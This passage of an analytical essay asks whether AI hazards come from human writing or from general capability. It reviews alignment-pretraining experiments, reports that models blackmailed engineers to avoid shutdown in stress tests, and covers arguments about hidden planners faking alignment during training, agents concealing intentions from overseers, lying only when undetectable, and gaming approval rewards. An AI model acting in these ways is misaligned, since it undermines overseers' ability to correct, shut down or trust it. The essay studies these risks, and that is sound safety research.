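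An agent trained without text could also carry cheating from one task to another, if it learned a general habit of looking for loopholes. But permission to cheat would not affect such an agent. The agent that drove its boat in circles for points had no concept of breaking a rule, so telling it that circling was allowed would have changed nothing. If a few words in the prompt can change what a language model learns from the same cheating, the model's understanding of those words must be part of the cause.

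### Stories about AI in the training data

Models learn early in post-training that the Assistant is an AI, so everything people have written about AI becomes relevant to how it should behave. Much of that writing is about machines that turn on their makers. Marks and colleagues call HAL 9000 and the Terminator bad role models, and report that assistants in the early stages of post-training sometimes say they want to take over the world to make paperclips.

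*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) is the most direct test of whether such writing matters. It compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in what their training data contained about AI. The first, taken from the *Deep Ignorance* project, was trained on unfiltered text. The second was trained on the same text without most discussion of AI and most unfavourable descriptions of other intelligent non-humans, which together made up about 9% of the main training data. The third and fourth were trained on the unfiltered text plus invented documents about AI in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the total. The AI behaved badly in the third model's documents and well in the fourth's.

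The researchers then gave each model 4,174 situations, each with a choice of two actions. In one, an AI has to design its own successor and can make it loyal to the developers' stated goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The researchers wrote the misaligned actions to be useful for many different goals, for example by preserving the AI or gaining it resources. The invented documents covered situations similar to 2,671 of these, and the researchers kept the other 1,503 separate to test whether the effect would carry over to situations the documents didn't cover.

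| Training data | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

*Results before post-training. Choosing at random would give 50%.*

The unfiltered model's 45% is close to chance, so ordinary writing about AI had not made it reliably hostile. This writing did have an effect, though, because the filtered model favoured the better action more often. Documents about badly behaved AI made little further difference, and none in situations they didn't cover. Documents about well-behaved AI improved behaviour far more than filtering did, even in new situations. Tice and colleagues think this is because many of those documents show an AI considering the harmful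 option and rejecting it, while the filtered model had hardly encountered such decisions.

The differences partly remained after post-training, which was identical for all four models. When a prompt also asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. After post-training, the model trained on extra bad examples behaved better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that clear examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in post-training. If so, stories about hostile AI may do less harm than people fear, as long as the model is post-trained afterwards.

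Choosing between two written options is very different from acting. The models were too weak to use tools or carry out a plan, and the researchers could afford to train each version only once. They mostly measured how a model expects an AI assistant to behave. Under the persona account, that expectation is still what matters, because the model produces the Assistant's behaviour from it.

An AI trained without human writing couldn't fail in this way, because it would have no stories about AI to imitate. It might still reach the same choices by reasoning, since the misaligned actions would help with many goals. The experiment shows that text can make a small model more or less likely to take such actions in the same situation, but not that good examples would restrain a much more capable system that had something to gain from them.

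A second-hand report suggests that similar methods work on larger models. Apolo's *Teaching Claude Why Rather Than What* reports that Anthropic found leading models resorting to measures such as blackmailing engineers in over 95% of severe stress tests, and attributed this to science fiction in the models' training data. Training on examples of ethical reasoning reportedly cut the rate to 3%. Even if the figures are right, the improvement shows only that the new training worked. Instrumental convergence also predicts blackmail that prevents a shutdown, and training on ethics could suppress such blackmail whatever its origin.

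### Where the character explanation may fail

Marks and colleagues don't know how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant's character explains. On one extreme view, the model is a neutral simulator, and any goals belong to the characters it simulates. They compare this to an operating system running a program. On the opposite view, the model has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant only as long as doing so serves those goals. AI researchers often picture this as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask.

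There are also possibilities in between. If a developer rewards a model for keeping users' attention, the model might learn to switch between characters until it finds one that holds a particular user's interest. The system as a whole would then behave as if it were trying to keep the user talking, but no single character would be trying to do so, so understanding the characters wouldn't reveal this behaviour.

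One experiment shows that the Assistant's preferences can affect text outside its own replies. The researchers wrote a user's message that offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 a pleasant task if a coin came up heads and a harmful one if it came up tails. They stopped the message just before the result and had the model complete it. The model wrote heads 88% of the time and tails 1% of the time. Across many versions of the experiment, it favoured whichever result led to the task it preferred, while the version that had only been pretrained gave the two results roughly equal chances. A pure simulator of users' messages would not be expected to favour either result. Marks and colleagues think either the model itself has acquired the Assistant's preferences or the Assistant's traits affect everything the model writes.

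Reinforcement learning could make the character less important. Programs have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without human examples, so goal-directed behaviour can develop where there is no character to imitate. Language models can already simulate people who pursue goals, which is currently easier than learning goal-directed behaviour without imitation, and post-training mostly involves things that a helpful person might do. This could change if developers train models to run hundreds of factories at once or to work with data that no person can perceive directly. Marks and colleagues did not notice their account becoming less useful in 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training, but they think it might later. If it does, the hazards of language models will increasingly resemble those of agents trained from scratch, and the contents of human writing will matter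 less.

### The argument that imitation is safe

Human writing describes panic and revenge, but also patience, honesty and care for strangers. Marks and colleagues report research which found that, in a model's internal representation of characters, the Assistant is close to helpful, professional people, even before post-training. This fits Byrnes's view that AI picks up decency as well as competence by imitating people. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he predicts that AI built without such imitation would be ruthless.

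Bad behaviour learned from human writing may also be easier to detect. If a model deceives someone because it is simulating a deceitful character, its internal activity should resemble its activity when it processes stories about liars. Researchers have plenty of these stories and can use them to learn which patterns to look for. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour in these models to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. An agent that discovered deception on its own, as a way to increase its reward, might represent it in a form that no one would recognise.

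In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that an advanced system trained only to imitate people would very probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained complete control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they had it, so a system that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of a human. Training pushes the system to become indistinguishable from people, so the better it imitates them, the less likely it should be to do something no person has done.

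Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments to the contrary. One, which is close to the worry about hostile AI in fiction, is that a model might treat its own recent output as the opening of a story about a superintelligence and continue the story by taking over the world. They reply that the model would be imitating a human author, and human authors don't know how to take over the world. An author can describe a machine doing so in general terms, but the text they typed wouldn't cause a takeover even if their keyboard were connected to the internet.

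Another argument is that "achieve this goal as well as possible" is a simpler rule than "achieve it as a human would", so a learning system might adopt the simpler rule by mistake. Cohen and Hutter answer that the training data would contradict the simpler rule. Even very careful people don't seize all the world's resources to make sure a paper is well written, and a system clever enough to seize them could surely notice this.

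The most elaborate objection is that a hidden planner might develop inside the model, imitate people faithfully during training to avoid being changed, and then pursue its own goal after release. But during training, the planner would only approve the output of whatever part of the model was doing the imitation. Approving everything takes no intelligence, so Cohen and Hutter expect training to replace the planner with something simpler. They also doubt that the planner would learn that it was inside a computer on Earth, because it could predict human behaviour without knowing this.

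Cohen and Hutter's main argument is persuasive for the systems it covers, but developers no longer release many systems of that kind. Leading chatbots go through reinforcement learning after pretraining, and Cohen and Hutter distinguish imitators from reinforcement learners, which choose actions to maximise reward whether or not a person would have done the same. The argument is also only about extinction, so it does not rule out lesser harms, such as a faithful imitation of a swindler defrauding people. People have never been able to make 10,000 copies of themselves and work day and night, so human history is a poor guide to what such a group could do, even if each copy behaved exactly like a person.

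This means Cohen and Hutter don't really contradict Russell. A model could have a human wish to survive and still be no more likely than a typical person to destroy humanity. Most people with ordinary human drives are not dangerous, partly because other people can stop them. The same drives would be more worrying in a system that was much harder to stop.

### Whether changing the data is enough

If a harmful tendency comes from particular writing, a developer can change the training text. Tice and colleagues found that this took fairly little data. When they added documents about well-behaved AI only in the last 1% of training before post-training, the finished model chose misaligned actions 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the documents appeared throughout. Adding them late took about a tenth as many documents. Average scores on seven tests of general ability fell from 49% to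 between 45% and 47%, so the models lost a little ability but remained about as general as before.

This counts against blaming text prediction itself, because the model that made misaligned choices 9% of the time learned by the same method, and from nearly the same data, as the model that made them 45% of the time. In dual-use biology, a developer has to find and remove every relevant document, but here good examples seem to reduce misaligned choices even when the bad ones stay in the training data.

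However, Tice and colleagues found that their good examples did not protect a model from emergent misalignment. A model can start with a good character and lose it through a small amount of harmful fine-tuning. Other measures help at that stage. Betley and colleagues cite work in which the wider misbehaviour appeared only when at least 75% of the programming examples were insecure, and in which a short period of harmless training afterwards greatly reduced it.

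Developers also have to decide what good behaviour is and write enough about it. Marks and colleagues want models to learn traits that few fictional characters have, such as comfort with being switched off or the ability to coordinate with many copies of themselves. Published accounts of how earlier chatbots behaved, including their failures, also become training data for later ones. The critics are right that a model trained on whatever people have written also learns from the villains in that writing, and that developers have to do extra work to counteract this.

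An agent trained by reinforcement learning alone would not learn from fictional villains, but its developer also could not use stories to shape its behaviour. To make the agent accept being switched off, the developer would have to create situations in which accepting it earned a reward. The agent might then learn some other goal that happened to fit those situations, as the CoinRun agent did when it learned to run to the right.

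## Whether a general AI trained without human text would gain the same abilities

If the hazards of language models come from general capability, an AI that became general without human text should be just as hazardous. Some safety researchers would like to build such an AI because they think it would be safer if it knew little about people. Others think it wouldn't stay ignorant, or that keeping it ignorant would have too many drawbacks.

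### AI without a model of people

Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, asked other safety researchers to work harder on AI that has no human model. One of their reasons is that "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space", meaning that a small change in a system's design could turn one into the other. Suppose a hospital's program predicts how patients will react to different explanations of an operation and chooses the clearest. If a coding mistake made it maximize signed consent forms instead of understanding, it could use the same predictions to pressure each patient into signing.

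A human model also makes an AI's work harder to check. Kumar and Garrabrant imagine asking an AI to design a city's transport system. Reviewers can judge only whether the design looks good, and an AI that knows what convinces people may produce designs that look good but work badly. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that half of the AI's designs are good and reviewers approve 90% of those. If the AI knows nothing about the reviewers, they might approve only 10% of the bad designs, so 90% of the approved designs would be good (0.45 / 0.50). If it has learned what impresses them, they might approve 80% of the bad designs while being just as careful, so only 53% of the approved designs would be good (0.45 / 0.85).

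Removing the human model doesn't completely solve this. Developers who reject every design that looks bad and adjust the system until they like the results may still select designs that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this selection pressure to be weaker, because it acts only when developers revise the system, while a system with a human model can optimize for approval all the time.

They suggest training AI in virtual worlds generated by a program, which they think would make it much less likely to develop models of humans than training on text and video made by people. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI on LessWrong, has similarly proposed raising AI agents in closed simulations that reveal nothing about computers or the outside world, and watching how they treat one another before trusting any of them outside. But Cannell's worlds are full of other agents, because he wants to see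 which ones are altruistic. An agent that grows up in such a society has to learn how other minds work, and some of that would probably help it deal with people.

### Why the ignorance might not last

Steven Byrnes doubts that developers could keep a capable agent from learning to manipulate people. He considers an agent with an ordinary goal, such as earning money, and no preference for or against manipulation. Instrumental convergence gives the agent a reason to influence people, and if it can choose how to spend its time, it can study and practise until it has the skill.

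Byrnes argues that a general AI could learn to influence people even if its developer built it from separate parts and switched off the one that deals with people. He says it would still need a part that can learn things nobody planned for, such as how to repair a machine that hasn't been invented yet, and this part could also learn to influence people. He compares this to autistic people who, in his view, learn to influence others through the same general reasoning they would use on a car engine, rather than through social instincts. He acknowledges that this view is controversial.

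The developer could instead try to keep the AI from finding out that people exist, as in the virtual worlds. Byrnes has two objections, and Kumar and Garrabrant had already raised versions of both. First, information about people is hard to keep out. The description of a transport task has to include something about the human passengers, and even an abstract puzzle contains clues about its designer. Second, an AI that knows nothing about people is hard to use. It might be able to prove any theorem, but it couldn't understand a request to make a neighbourhood more pleasant, and its owners would have to specify every wish exactly.

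An agent has an incentive to learn manipulation only if it knows there is somebody to manipulate. An agent that stacks blocks in a sealed world has no reason to study psychology, however intelligent it is. Byrnes's argument is much stronger for an agent that works among people, as most developers would want it to. The argument therefore supports the claim that any *useful* general AI would learn to persuade, but an isolated one might not.

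Byrnes thinks changing the agent's motives is more promising. A developer could train a detector to recognise when the agent is thinking about manipulating someone, and connect it so that the agent finds the idea unattractive and drops it. He expects developers could build a detector that mostly works, but one that always works may be impossible.

### The loss of human oversight

Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, raised a different objection with Garrabrant. If people monitor how an AI thinks and correct it when it goes wrong, the AI will probably learn about them to satisfy them. To keep it ignorant of people, developers would have to give up most of this oversight, even though the oversight might do far more for safety than the ignorance would.

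Garrabrant thought these were separate dangers. A system that models humans might manipulate people, and one without close oversight might learn to think in the wrong way. He wanted researchers to work on both, and thought they had neglected the first. Shah thought a plan with very little human modelling was much less likely to succeed, but he agreed it would be worth steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

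The two positions differ on which risk to accept. Neither depends on general intelligence automatically producing knowledge of people. If general intelligence did produce it, there would be no choice between the risks.

### What a system knows and what it can learn

Part of the dispute over text disappears once we separate what a system already knows from what it could learn. Many dangerous facts are contingent, meaning that they could have been otherwise and that somebody had to observe them. Suppose H₁ says that a certain virus enters human cells through protein A, and H₂ says that it uses protein B. After seeing data D, an ideal learner compares the two using Bayes' rule:

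P(H₁ | D) / P(H₂ | D) = [P(D | H₁) / P(D | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

A learner in a simulated world with invented creatures and chemistry would see the same things whichever protein the real virus used. The first ratio on the right is therefore 1, and the learner never changes its initial opinion about the protein, however intelligent it is or however long it spends in the simulation.

Other abilities, such as finding flaws in software, depend much less on facts about our world. Poker programs have learned to bluff by playing against copies of themselves, so at least a simple form of deception doesn't require human examples. But knowing what people in particular fall for is a separate ability, and Dezfouli's adversary needed records of human players to learn it.

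| Ability | In a sealed simulation | After release into the world |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, and flaws in programs it can read | It can work them out by reasoning | The same, with more programs to examine |
| Real chemistry and biology | Only what the simulation copies accurately | By reading or experiment |
| Bluffing and bargaining | From other agents, if there are any | From people too |
| Human languages and particular human weaknesses | Only what leaks in | From writing and conversation |

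After release, a system trained without human text could read it, but would first have to learn a language, probably through something close to a language model's pretraining. By the time it could follow a virology paper, it too would have learned from human text. Unlike a language model, though, it would already have been a capable agent when it started learning from text.

The claim that any general AI would have dangerous knowledge is therefore false for a sealed system, but plausible for one that can read anything. Controlling access would matter as much here as it does for a filtered language model with a search engine. A developer could supply a library that omits dual-use biology, but a capable agent with an internet connection might be able to find the omitted material.

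### How general agents without text have become

DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, described in 2023, is an early example of generality without human text. It learned by reinforcement in a simulated three-dimensional world, where a program generated an enormous variety of tasks by combining objects, goals and hidden rules. On unfamiliar tasks, it experimented, worked out the rules and improved over a few attempts, about as quickly as human players did. Its parameters did not change during these attempts, so the improvement came from its memory of what it had just tried.

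The agent was general within its world, since it could master tasks its developers had never trained it on. But it had learned nothing about viruses or what frightens people. We should expect this if general learning ability and contingent knowledge come from different sources. The evidence is modest, though, because a system that can rearrange objects in a simulator is much narrower than a person or a language model.

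Byrnes explains in *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* why such agents have been safe so far. He describes a program that learned to win five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an unlimited board by requesting moves so far away that its opponent crashed. Its only goal was to win, but it had no representation of a world outside the game, and its programmers could fix each trick after they saw it. Those protections come from the setting and would disappear if developers built agents that could carry out clever plans in the real world.

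### Plans to build superintelligence from experience

David Silver, who helped create DeepMind's Go programs, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, want to go much further. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that new agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning "predominantly from experience". They acknowledge that training on human data has made language models remarkably general, but expect experience to become the more important source of improvement.

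Silver has since founded Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that intends to do without human data. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* that it raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest first funding round in Europe. Sequoia Capital, an investor, describes the method in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as "No pre-training. No imitation." The agent would learn from the consequences of its actions in a world built to teach it. Index Ventures, another investor, says in *The Superlearner* that the system, if successful, will rediscover language, science, mathematics and technology and then go beyond them.

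The company doesn't seem to have released any results yet. In June, it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, according to *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026). By September, it had hired six more people it calls cofounders. Three of them had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a program that beat leading players at the video game StarCraft II.

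Silver's earlier system AlphaZero learned Go and chess without studying human games and became stronger than programs that had studied them. But AlphaStar, another of his systems, began by imitating recordings of human players, because StarCraft offers so many possible actions that a beginner playing at random learns very little. The real world offers many more, so a system that starts with no human examples will need some other way to reach the point where it can learn from its experiments.

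Silver hopes that world models will be part of the answer, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*. World models are the predictors in the recipe for building an agent, so this approach gives the agent a goal and a way to plan from the beginning.

Sutton has also founded a company. In the Sequoia Capital interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and his cofounder, Khurram Javed, describe what they call the big world hypothesis. They think the world is so much more complicated than any agent or simulator that an agent must keep updating its approximations. If they are right, an agent could become a good learner in a sealed simulation but could not learn enough there about our world. It would have to continue learning in the real world, where it would encounter people and their writing.

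### What the builders say about safety

According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, Silver and Sutton accept that agents that learn by doing may be harder to control than conventional software, but think that continuous interaction could also make them safer. An agent could notice that it was causing unintended harm and adjust. Developers could refine its rewards using feedback from users. Some progress would also have to wait for real-world results, such as those of a medical study.

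An agent that notices harm will change its behaviour only if its reward gives it a reason to. User feedback could do that, but it would also give the agent a reason to study its users, so developers would lose the independence that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted. In *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, Byrnes imagines an agent that receives a reward whenever its supervisor presses an "approve" button. The agent could get the button pressed by helping the supervisor or by kidnapping the supervisor's children.

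The delays are more reassuring in medicine, where an agent can't finish a five-year study in a week, however intelligent it is. They offer little protection in areas where an agent can get quick results, such as programming or online conversation. They also wouldn't slow an agent that does most of its learning in a fast simulation, as Ineffable's investors describe.

Yann LeCun has proposed a system that would use a world model to plan the actions that best meet its objectives. Its designers would build in some of these objectives permanently, including guardrails against harming people. LeCun argues that the system would be controllable because every action would have to satisfy its objectives, whereas a language model only produces likely text.

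This would be an advantage if the designers could specify the right cost functions. But to apply a guardrail against harming people, the system would have to recognise people and predict what would hurt them, so it would need a fairly good model of humans. LeCun also wants it to learn largely from video, which is full of people. The system would therefore have the knowledge that Kumar and Garrabrant hoped to leave out, and it would be an agent from the start.

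Byrnes replied to both proposals. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he agrees that powerful AI will probably come from reinforcement learning. He strongly disagrees with leading researchers who say they already know, in outline, how to make these agents obey people or care about them.

### The human precedent

People are general learners, and the first people had no text to learn from. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* points out that humanity invented language, science and industry without anyone supplying training data. On a smaller scale, deaf children in Nicaragua who had no common language created their own sign language after new schools brought them together in the late 1970s and 1980s.

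But no individual did any of this alone. The Nicaraguan children needed one another, and each generation of scientists learned from the last, mostly through language. The human example therefore supports the claim that general intelligence can eventually produce all the hazards, but it also suggests that this takes either a very long time or a society that passes on what it learns.

Byrnes argues that today's language models lack part of this ability. He doubts that millions of them, sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, would develop whole new sciences as people would. He thinks a language model can imitate someone who has studied a branch of mathematics for a month, but can't imitate the process of learning well enough to create a branch nobody has written about.

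A reader of that post objected that a perfect imitation of people would invent things as people do, so such a failure would only show that the models were imperfect imitators. Nobody has run the experiment, and the systems are changing quickly. Both humans and Byrnes's hypothetical agent could generate knowledge missing from their training, so no filter or sealed library would stop such an agent from rediscovering dangerous chemistry once it had a laboratory, though it would have to do the research itself.

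### The order in which the abilities arrive

The two approaches might eventually lead to equally capable systems, but they would pass through different stages on the way.

| Ability | Language model | Agent trained without text |
|---|---|---|
| **Pursuing goals** | Developers add it after pretraining | Present from the start, at first in a simulation |
| **Dual-use knowledge** | Arrives during pretraining unless developers filter the data | Arrives once the agent can read or run experiments |
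| **Persuasion** | Language and a human model arrive during pretraining | Arrives once the agent meets people and learns their language |

Training with text and training without it also have different costs. The world's writing already exists, and a single round of pretraining on it teaches a model chemistry, languages and a broad understanding of people. Once one company has paid for the training, others can use the model cheaply, or copy it if the parameters are public. A developer who doesn't use text must first build environments and rewards rich enough to produce a general learner. Ineffable raised more than a billion dollars before it had shown that this can be done.

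This would probably mean that fewer people and organizations had such agents at first, but that advantage might not last. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton and Javed say they are aiming for a mind with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. If anyone achieves that, a general agent could be much cheaper to run than today's large language models.

For misuse, the order in which language models gain abilities looks worse. Suppose one user in a million would use an AI to attempt mass harm. A model with 100 million users would have about 100 such people, while a system that only its developer could use might have none. The model could help them before it was capable enough to be dangerous on its own, and nobody can recall parameters that people have already downloaded. Early persuasive skill is a similar problem because a campaign or a gang of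 swindlers can use it even if the model has no goals.

The danger from each user still depends on how much the model helps, and the laboratory trial with novices found no clear effect on its main measure. Filtering can also reduce the dangerous knowledge in a widely copied model. These are reasons to think developers could make the language-model order safer, although many may not try.

### Byrnes's case that agency first is worse

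Byrnes thinks the greater danger is an agent with its own aims, which could do harm without a malicious user. In his February 2026 post, *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he starts by asking how any AI could do something very difficult, such as running an innovative company for years. Random actions would almost never succeed, so something must be selecting good ones. He thinks only two ways of selecting them work in practice.

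The AI can imitate people who know what they are doing. *Foom & Doom 2* calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior", because a model that has learned to predict what a person would write can also write it. Alternatively, the AI can search for actions that bring about a desired result, which Byrnes calls consequentialism. Unlike imitation, this search keeps only what helps achieve the result.

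Byrnes argues that the search leads an agent to pursue harmless objectives ruthlessly. Given the objective "it's good if the human is happy", the agent would try to make happiness as probable as possible, and forcibly drugging people would be an effective plan. "It's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying", because the developers can punish only the lies they detect. In *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, he adds that greater intelligence won't fix this, because training rewards the agent for doing what the code specifies, even if the agent understands that its programmers meant something else.

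On this view, an agent that learned to read late would be especially dangerous because it would already have goals and be good at pursuing them. It would study chemistry and psychology for whatever helped it achieve those goals. A language model learns from the same texts without having any goals, so people have some time to see what it knows, test how persuasive it is and argue about safeguards before developers turn it into a capable agent.

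Byrnes doubts that noticing ruthless behaviour while an agent is still weak and confined would be enough for developers to fix it. We have already had decades to study small agents that pursue only their scores, he argues, and still don't know how to make one care about people. A more capable agent might also realise that someone could shut it down, and so hide what it intended to do.

The best objection is that people choose their actions by reinforcement learning and planning, as Byrnes himself says, yet most of us are not ruthless. He thinks evolution solved the problem by giving us social instincts, so a solution probably exists for AI too. He is trying to find it, but he claims that nobody has it now. The lack of a solution is a serious reason not to build these agents soon, but it doesn't show that agents trained without text must always be worse.

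His evidence also comes mostly from narrow agents. The noughts-and-crosses program had no concept of a fair game, so it could hardly have chosen to play one. A much more general agent would understand fairness. Byrnes has an argument for why this understanding wouldn't affect its goals, but no one has been able to test it on an agent that understands that much without having been trained to imitate people.

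Even if he is right about the order, language models may offer only a delay. Byrnes expects one of two outcomes. In one, language models remain imitators and never reach superintelligence, so developers move to another paradigm. In the other, they reach it because developers have changed them to rely on consequentialism. He expects the influence of pretraining to fade if a model keeps learning from its own successes for long enough.

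A reader of the February post suggested that a model first trained to imitate humans might instead keep human-like goals as reinforcement learning made it more capable. Developers could look for early signs of this by training the same model on longer and longer tasks and checking at each stage whether it still declines to tell a profitable lie that its trainers could not detect.
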